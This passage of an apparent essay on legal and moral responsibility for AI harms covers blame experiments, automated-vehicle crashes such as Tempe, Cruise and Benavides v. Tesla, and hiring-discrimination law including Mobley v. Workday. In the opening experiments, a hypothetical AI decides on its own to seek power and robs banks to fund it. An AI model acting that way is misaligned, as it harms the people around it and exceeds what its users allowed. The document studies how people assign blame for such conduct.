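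Once an AI chooses its own method, further independence seems to add little to the blame it receives. In one version of another study by Carro and Lagnado, the AI decided on its own to seek power and then robbed banks to pay for it. Participants blamed it no more than the AI that had only been asked to make money (73 against 74 out of 100).

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, looked instead at the reasons people gave. Across three studies, 1,153 American participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant or told an emergency patient to wait. Participants who blamed the machine itself also blamed its developer slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This is only a correlation, but if people were using the machine as a scapegoat, one would expect those who blamed it to blame the developer less.

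Lima and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more autonomous by telling some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had. The sentence they used nearly summarises Matthias's argument from learning machines, so the result gives some reason to doubt that the argument would persuade a jury. A longer explanation or an expert witness might do better.

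When the AI's stated reason for rejecting the applicant was that she was a woman, participants blamed the developer and the company using the AI more, but they did not blame the AI more. An innocuous explanation did not change how much they blamed any of the three, which is disappointing for those who hope explainable systems will make it easier to hold people responsible.

If these results carry over to court, a developer's lawyers would gain little by giving the delivery robot a human name, and a claimant could write about a "rogue AI" without excusing the developer.

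### When the machine seems to have no motive

A company may do better by comparing its software with a human employee. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, described a technology company that hired almost no women because their applications were scored low. Some participants were told that a human resources specialist had scored the applications, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. In the main test, with 770 Americans, average outrage was 73 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, a fairly small difference of 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42). Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

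The researchers had started with 240 people, found no significant difference, and recruited more. Adding people after checking the result makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers disclosed it, and five further studies found the same pattern. In the largest, with about 1,500 people in the UK, the effect was smaller (d = 0.26). The effect also appeared among 155 technology workers in Norway, and was largest for those who said they knew most about AI.

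Less outrage at the discrimination did not always mean less outrage at the company. In one study, participants ended up about equally angry with the company whichever screener it had used. In another, participants were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

People also attribute the makers' motives to the machine. Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm doing the same thing in each case but varied the firm it came from. When the firm was known for treating women badly, the algorithm caused as much outrage as a human did (both 5.8 on a seven-point scale). Outrage fell to 5.0 when the firm was founded and run by women.

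One of the same researchers also co-wrote a paper with a contrary result, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). Its four studies had 1,252 participants, who saw more sexism in an algorithm than in a human who had made the same decision. So it is not settled whether algorithms or humans seem more prejudiced, and a company could not count on the public to assume that its software meant no harm.

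### When a person shares control

Including another person in a story can reduce the blame people place on a machine more reliably than describing the machine's mind does. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans about stories in which a car with a main driver and a standby driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, out of 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

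In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved. Participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, and they blamed a human (87) and a machine (84) almost equally. In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human. When the machine was driving and the human was on standby, the human's blame score was 73 and the machine's was 57. When the human was driving and the machine was on standby, the scores were 78 for the human and 53 for the machine. When machines filled both roles and made the same two mistakes, each scored about 68.

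These figures come from 786 people. A second study, of 779 people, found the same pattern and included a car with no human driver. The machine scored 76 in that case, compared with 60 or 49 when it shared control. Some participants in this study rated the car and others rated its manufacturer, and the researchers pooled the answers, so the result is only rough evidence about companies. People thought the human and machine drivers were equally competent, so a difference in perceived competence does not explain the gap between their scores. The gap disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five.

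The delivery robot's collision was also a double mistake, since the robot took a dangerous route and the employee at the screen failed to stop it. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that people would put more of the blame on the employee, which gives the courier company a reason to keep somebody at the screen even if that person can't do much. The researchers warned that juries would be too lenient with car makers in such cases, and thought federal safety rules might be needed to compensate. But a jury held Tesla liable in the *Benavides* case in 2025, and Carro and Lagnado cite a study from that year in which people blamed the automated vehicles more than the humans.

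In the bank experiments, the user was the one who received less blame when others were involved. The user who had only asked for money scored 50 for blame when the story mentioned just the user and the AI. Adding a careless developer lowered the user's blame but not the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model that planned the break-ins and a tool that carried them out lowered the user's blame to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The drivers in Awad and colleagues' stories may have fared much worse because they had an explicit job and failed at it.

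Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human decided to rob the banks. The human scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. People are willing to blame an AI that acts alone, but they still expect more of a person.

### Doctors who ignore the machine

A study of medical negligence comes closest to a trial in this research. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants then judged, on a seven-point scale, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability.

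Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
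| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In all three samples, participants judged the doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose most favorably, and the one who rejected that advice least favorably. In 2020 the gap between the two was very large (d = 1.14). The 2020 participants also judged a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on the AI's advice slightly more favorably than one who gave the normal dose against its advice. Legal scholars had worried that negligence law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, and this is some evidence that it wouldn't.

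The American gap shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in the 2023 replication. In 2020 the average rating of the doctor who rejected standard advice was slightly on the unreasonable side of the scale's midpoint of 4, but by 2023 it was on the reasonable side. The doctors ranked in the same order both times, but a lawyer who relied on the 2020 figures would overestimate the danger of overruling the machine.

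German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too preferred the colleague who accepted standard advice (6.03 against 5.31).

Neither study covered the company that built the AI. If following the AI's advice protects the doctor, an injured patient has more reason to sue the developer, but a jury would not necessarily blame the developer more.

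### From a rating to a verdict

Vignettes tell participants facts that the two sides would contest in court. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the developer had skipped its safety tests. At a trial, the pedestrian's lawyers would have to prove this, and the developer would dispute their evidence. Tobia and colleagues told participants which treatment had caused the harm, and acknowledge that real jurors would hear opposing experts. Participants in these experiments also did not have to persuade anyone, whereas real jurors have to agree on a verdict.

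Most participants came from online panels that pay small sums for short surveys, and researchers discard many of the answers. Awad and colleagues had people copy out a 169-character paragraph to show they were serious. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people, about a third of those who finished, for failing comprehension checks. Their results were much the same with everyone included, which is reassuring because a court can't exclude every juror who misunderstands the facts.

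The data also predate widespread use of chatbots. Awad and colleagues collected theirs in 2017, and Joo's come from early 2022. Lima and colleagues found that reading one sentence did not change how autonomous people thought a machine was, but several years of using AI agents might change those views considerably, in either direction.

Rating blame also differs from awarding damages. Participants could give the developer 82 out of 100 without anyone having to pay, whereas a jury has to decide whether the company is liable and, if so, how much it owes for the injury. A person might blame a company heavily for a broken wrist and still award only enough to cover the medical bills.

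Free ratings are better than Joo's forced shares for finding out whether people think less of a company when its machine seems to have a mind, but forced shares are closer to what jurors do in many American states. Jurors there who find several parties at fault must divide the responsibility into percentages that add up to 100. The verdict form normally lists people and companies, not software, so a juror who thinks that Tony deserves a tenth of the responsibility would have to give that tenth to someone else. Joo's experiment can't show whether it would go back to the company.

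## Crashes of automated vehicles

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the fault for a death between a distracted driver and Tesla, which made his car and the software helping him drive it. Responsibility in such cases depends heavily on whether the software was assisting a driver or driving the car itself.

### Who counts as the driver

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, explains the difference between driver assistance and automated driving. A driver assistance system can steer, brake and keep its distance from the car in front, but a human is always driving and has to watch for hazards. An automated driving system does all the driving, even if only on certain roads or in good weather. On the scale engineers use, Levels 0 to 2 are assistance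 and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, despite its name, and Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are Level 4.

If a car on Autopilot runs a red light, the law treats the person at the wheel as having run it. If the driver's seat is empty, police and injured people have to pursue a company. It is harder to say who is responsible when software does all the driving and a company pays someone to watch it, as Uber did in Tempe.

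### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
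|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | It continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software held back from braking for one second |
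| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

Learned systems can be expected to misclassify objects, but Uber's engineers had made this mistake much more dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object with no known direction. The engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally saw people cross that way.

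Uber had also chosen the one-second delay deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

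Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The board also listed contributing causes. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and found that Herzberg had crossed unsafely, possibly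 because of drugs.

None of this is a finding of legal fault. The board's rules prevent it from assigning blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked its counterpart in another county to decide whether to charge the company. In a short letter dated 4 March 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" but did not explain why. The board adopted its report that November. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported, and had stopped testing in Arizona.

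Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job had been to watch the road.

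### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that crushes to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that in both cases people blamed the operators for failures that the automation's design had helped cause.

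Vasquez fits this description only in part, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's site, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That is a good question about backup drivers in general, but an attentive operator in Tempe would not have had to react instantly. But the board said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber gave Vasquez that task, took away her colleague and rarely checked on her. I don't think it was unfair to blame Vasquez, but she was the only one to face criminal charges, which supports Elish.

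In a similar case near Los Angeles on 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway on Autopilot at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. His case is believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using such a system, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison but received two years' probation. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune (2023). Experts cited in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on these systems.

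In the month the restitution was reported, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The recall makes it seem more likely that Aziz Riad took the blame for a failure of the system, but it doesn't prove that the defect contributed to his crash. Because of his plea, there was no trial where either side could have tested whether it did.

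Criminal law probably tends to produce this result because mens rea is easier to prove for one person who looked away than for a company whose engineers each designed only part of the system. Civil law can more easily hold both responsible.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, with no one in the driver's seat to blame. A hit-and-run driver had struck the woman as she crossed against a red light and knocked her into the taxi's path. According to Local News Matters (2024), the taxi ran her over and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

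Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but here it did serious harm because the software had located the woman incorrectly. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, so no court decided whether the design was defective or Cruise was negligent.

The authorities punished Cruise for how it reported the crash. Its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge as long as the company keeps its promises.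 Cruise promised, among other things, to cooperate with further investigations and submit annual reports. Officials deferred the prosecution partly because Cruise had investigated itself promptly, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reports that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million and that California had revoked its permit. Losing the permit surely cost Cruise far more than the two fines. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

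The charge required intent by people at Cruise, not by the car, so prosecutors only had to look at what those people had told the government. Such a charge is useful for holding a company accountable, but it depends on someone having lied. If Cruise had reported the dragging accurately, prosecutors could not have brought this charge, even though the woman's injuries would have been just as bad.

### Benavides v. Tesla

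On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. Angulo and her family sued Tesla.

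They argued that the car had a design defect and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about Autopilot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three technologies that they said the car should have had:

- geofencing, to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
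- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The jury heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot and about other crashes. In closing, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that the very name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data that the car had recorded just before the crash, the Associated Press reported. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. Champagne worries that a careless developer may escape blame because outsiders can't prove anything, and this was a practical concern in this case.

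Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and in Tesla's view people do not need a warning label to tell them to watch the road. The Chamber adds that the plaintiffs could not name any car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road can also stop for threats that do not exist and cause a collision behind it.

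The argument about what other cars could do is weaker than it sounds. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and hands-free driving restricted to mapped highways. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. So Tesla had reason to know about the problem and at least two proposed solutions.

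Tesla has a better argument in the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator. If geofencing had blocked Autopilot on that road, he might still have dropped his phone, bent down and kept his foot on the pedal. The plaintiffs answered that he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car, and McGee testified that he had expected it to brake for an obstacle. The same issue may arise over a more recent crash in Texas, where a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

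The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owes only its share of that. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct, so the jury's percentages do not reduce them. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the amounts Tesla owes each plaintiff, and the full awards can be calculated from those.

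| | Full award | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | about $243 million |

Punitive damages make up over 80% of what Tesla owes. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so this part of the case depended on what people at Tesla knew and did, and Autopilot's lack of intentions would not have helped the company.

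The verdict is also the clearest evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim, in which the nearest human absorbs all the blame. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, and experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that people often blame the human more when a human and a machine both make mistakes. But the jury also held Tesla liable for damages large enough to matter to its engineers.

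### The appeal

Tesla may not have to pay the full amount. In August 2025, it asked the trial court for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award (Tesla, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

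One dispute is over Florida's cap, which generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says the cap should be based on its own $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total to about $170 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, and the jury's $200 million is within it. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

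Tesla also argued that the full compensation should be no more than $69 million, and that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's own share of the compensation. If Tesla won on both points but remained 33% liable, it would owe about $23 million in compensation and at most another $23 million in punitive damages. The total, at most about $46 million, would be less than the $60 million settlement that Tesla had turned down before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

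### Deciding in advance

A legislature can decide who is responsible before a crash happens. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by changing the legal role of the person in the driver's seat. When a government-authorised self-driving feature is switched on, that person becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

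The company behind the feature, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise could have faced prosecution for this offence had it operated in Britain. Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 Act, which makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

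The government aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act would not have protected McGee or Aziz Riad, because Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it and so could not qualify for authorisation. It also would not protect a test operator like Vasquez, whose system was still in development. The people most likely to become moral crumple zones therefore remain liable. But the Act bans marketing likely to make people think a car can drive itself when it can't, which deals with one reason drivers stop paying attention.

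German law treats the human as the driver for longer. Since 2017, anyone who switches on a highly automated driving function has legally remained the driver while it steers. They may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over promptly when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that they should. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas, with a "technical supervisor" who can shut a car down remotely and approve its manoeuvres.

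In both situations, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable to people the car injures, as keepers of ordinary cars already were. Germany caps this liability but doubled the cap to €10 million for automated driving. A family with a claim like the Herzbergs' would not have to prove what the software did wrong. The keeper's insurer could then argue with the manufacturer about who should bear the cost.

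California has dealt with the smaller problem of ticketing a car that has no driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because their forms required a human driver. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it lets the department, which can restrict or suspend permits, learn about a pattern of bad driving before someone is injured. For the delivery robot, a similar notice after an early near miss might have been enough to get the shortcut removed.

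### What the famous cases leave out

Tesla has settled most of the lawsuits over fatal Autopilot crashes that came close to trial. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, it settled another in September 2026, over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The terms are confidential. The judge had dismissed one claim but let the plaintiffs pursue another, that Tesla had fraudulently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. In June, Tesla had settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system, which also requires human supervision.

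The few cases that reach a jury are a poor sample of all claims, because a company can settle the ones it expects to lose and courts dismiss some of the weak ones. *Benavides* might be unusually strong, or Tesla may have misjudged it. The cases also involve old cars. McGee's crash happened more than six years before the verdict, and Tesla has changed its software many times since.

Court trials don't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, because avoided crashes don't lead to lawsuits. Finding out requires comparing crashes with the distance driven. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did this with liability claims, using over 500,000 claims against human drivers as a benchmark. Over 25.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. The researchers estimated that human drivers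 would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's cars had 88% and 92% fewer claims.

Liability claims are a good measure for this purpose, because they leave out many crashes that were clearly the other driver's fault. But two injury claims is a small number, and Waymo could have had so few by luck even if its true rate were about seven over that distance. That would still be fewer than a third as many as human drivers. Both claims were also still open, and Waymo had an interest in the result.

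Waymo's later crash data cover much more driving, with 127 million miles travelled without a human driver by September 2025. The company estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Deaths are harder to compare because even average human drivers would be expected to have only one or two over that distance, given the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. The figures also don't measure the safety of Tesla's supervised systems, which work differently and have a human to catch some of their mistakes.

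A good average safety record does not settle who was at fault in a particular crash. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, it would be hard to call the braking careless. But NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously, since it was passing a school at drop-off time.

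## Lawsuits over automated decisions about people

American employers can be liable for discrimination they did not intend. Suppose the courier company buys software to screen applications for jobs watching its delivery robots. The software has learned from the records of past staff to mark down any applicant with a gap in employment. It has no information about applicants' sex, but a larger share of the women than of the men have taken time off to raise children.

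A woman whom the software screens out could sue for disparate treatment or disparate impact. To prove disparate treatment, she must show that the company treated her worse because she is a woman. This requires intent but not ill will, so an openly sex-based rule counts even if the company meant well. To prove disparate impact, she must show that an apparently neutral practice shuts out women at a higher rate, and the company then has to justify the practice.

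The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, which kept out Black workers disproportionately and had little to do with the work. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court replied that the "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem employment procedures" that hold one group back. Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

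1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

The courier company might show that people without gaps stay in the job longer. The woman might answer that the software predicts how long people stay just as well when it ignores gaps for childcare. Nobody has to prove intent at any step, whether the company's, its supplier's or the software's.

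Intent still affects what a plaintiff can win. Under Title VII, someone who proves only disparate impact can receive back pay or a court order, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. So a company can still limit what it owes by showing that it meant no harm.

### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

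Here are three invented employers that use the same screening software.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier company | 200 of 400 (50%) | 108 of 300 (36%) | 0.72 | Less than once in 1,000 |
| Corner shop | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | About two times in three |
| Supermarket chain | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) | 9,000 of 20,000 (45%) | 0.90 | Practically never |

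The courier company fails the test, but would have passed if 12 more women had got through. The shop has the worst ratio, but its numbers are too small to conclude much from. The chain passes easily, although 1,000 more women would have got through if they had done so at the same rate as men. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well as the ratio. Significance matters more for screening software than it did for Duke Power's test, because one supplier may handle applications for thousands of employers, so a gap that looks tolerable can affect many people.

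### Washington abandons the theory

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December, and the Transportation and Labor departments did the same in mid-2026. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact in a final rule of April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978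 guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree.

The Office of Legal Counsel made the legal argument for all this in an opinion it gave the EEOC on 9 June 2026. The opinion relies on a case in which New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination. The Office argues that disparate impact law pushes employers into this sort of racial balancing, and that the Constitution forbids the government to encourage it.

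The worry is reasonable, because a courier company with a ratio of 0.72 could add points to women's scores until it reached 0.8. It could also tell the software to ignore career gaps for everybody, which seems much less objectionable. But the Office maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, and it cites a ruling that extends similar reasoning to sex. That leaves an employer who discovers the problem with little room to fix it.

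The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intent. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and they could be liable only for arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job. Hardly any learned screening system would fail that test, because developers train them to predict something employers want. On this reading, a company could defend itself very effectively by saying that neither its staff nor its software intended to discriminate.

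Courts have not adopted this reading. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion lacks the force of law, and private claimants can still sue under Title VII and state laws, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). But they have lost powerful government support, and an applicant without a government investigator has to find the evidence alone. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, cited the "inherent biases" of AI hiring tools in objecting to the new enforcement plan, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

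### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its screening tools rejected more than 100 of his applications. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers decide whom to reject.

On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier, Workday, could be liable under discrimination statutes as an employer's agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes how she distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, which employers use in hiring without delegating any responsibility to them. She also imagined a supplier that built software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without employers'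 knowledge. Without the agency theory, nobody would be liable, and she closed this responsibility gap by reading the statutes broadly. Accepting Workday's argument, she wrote, "would allow companies to escape liability for hiring decisions" by handing them to someone else or to AI, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her.

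In the same ruling, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. He could try to add those claims back if the company's documents showed such intent. The disparate impact claims survived, but the case would probably have ended with this ruling if they had also required intent.

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday argued that the applicants and employers differed too much for one case. Judge Lin answered that the central issue, whether the recommendation system disadvantages older people, was the same for everyone. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match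 "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said this was not a recommendation, but she was not persuaded. The standard at this stage is low, and the order's only effect was to allow the notices.

Workday then argued, in January 2026, that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country agree, as HR Dive reports. Judge Lin ruled against Workday in March and refused in July to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still consider the question after a final judgment.

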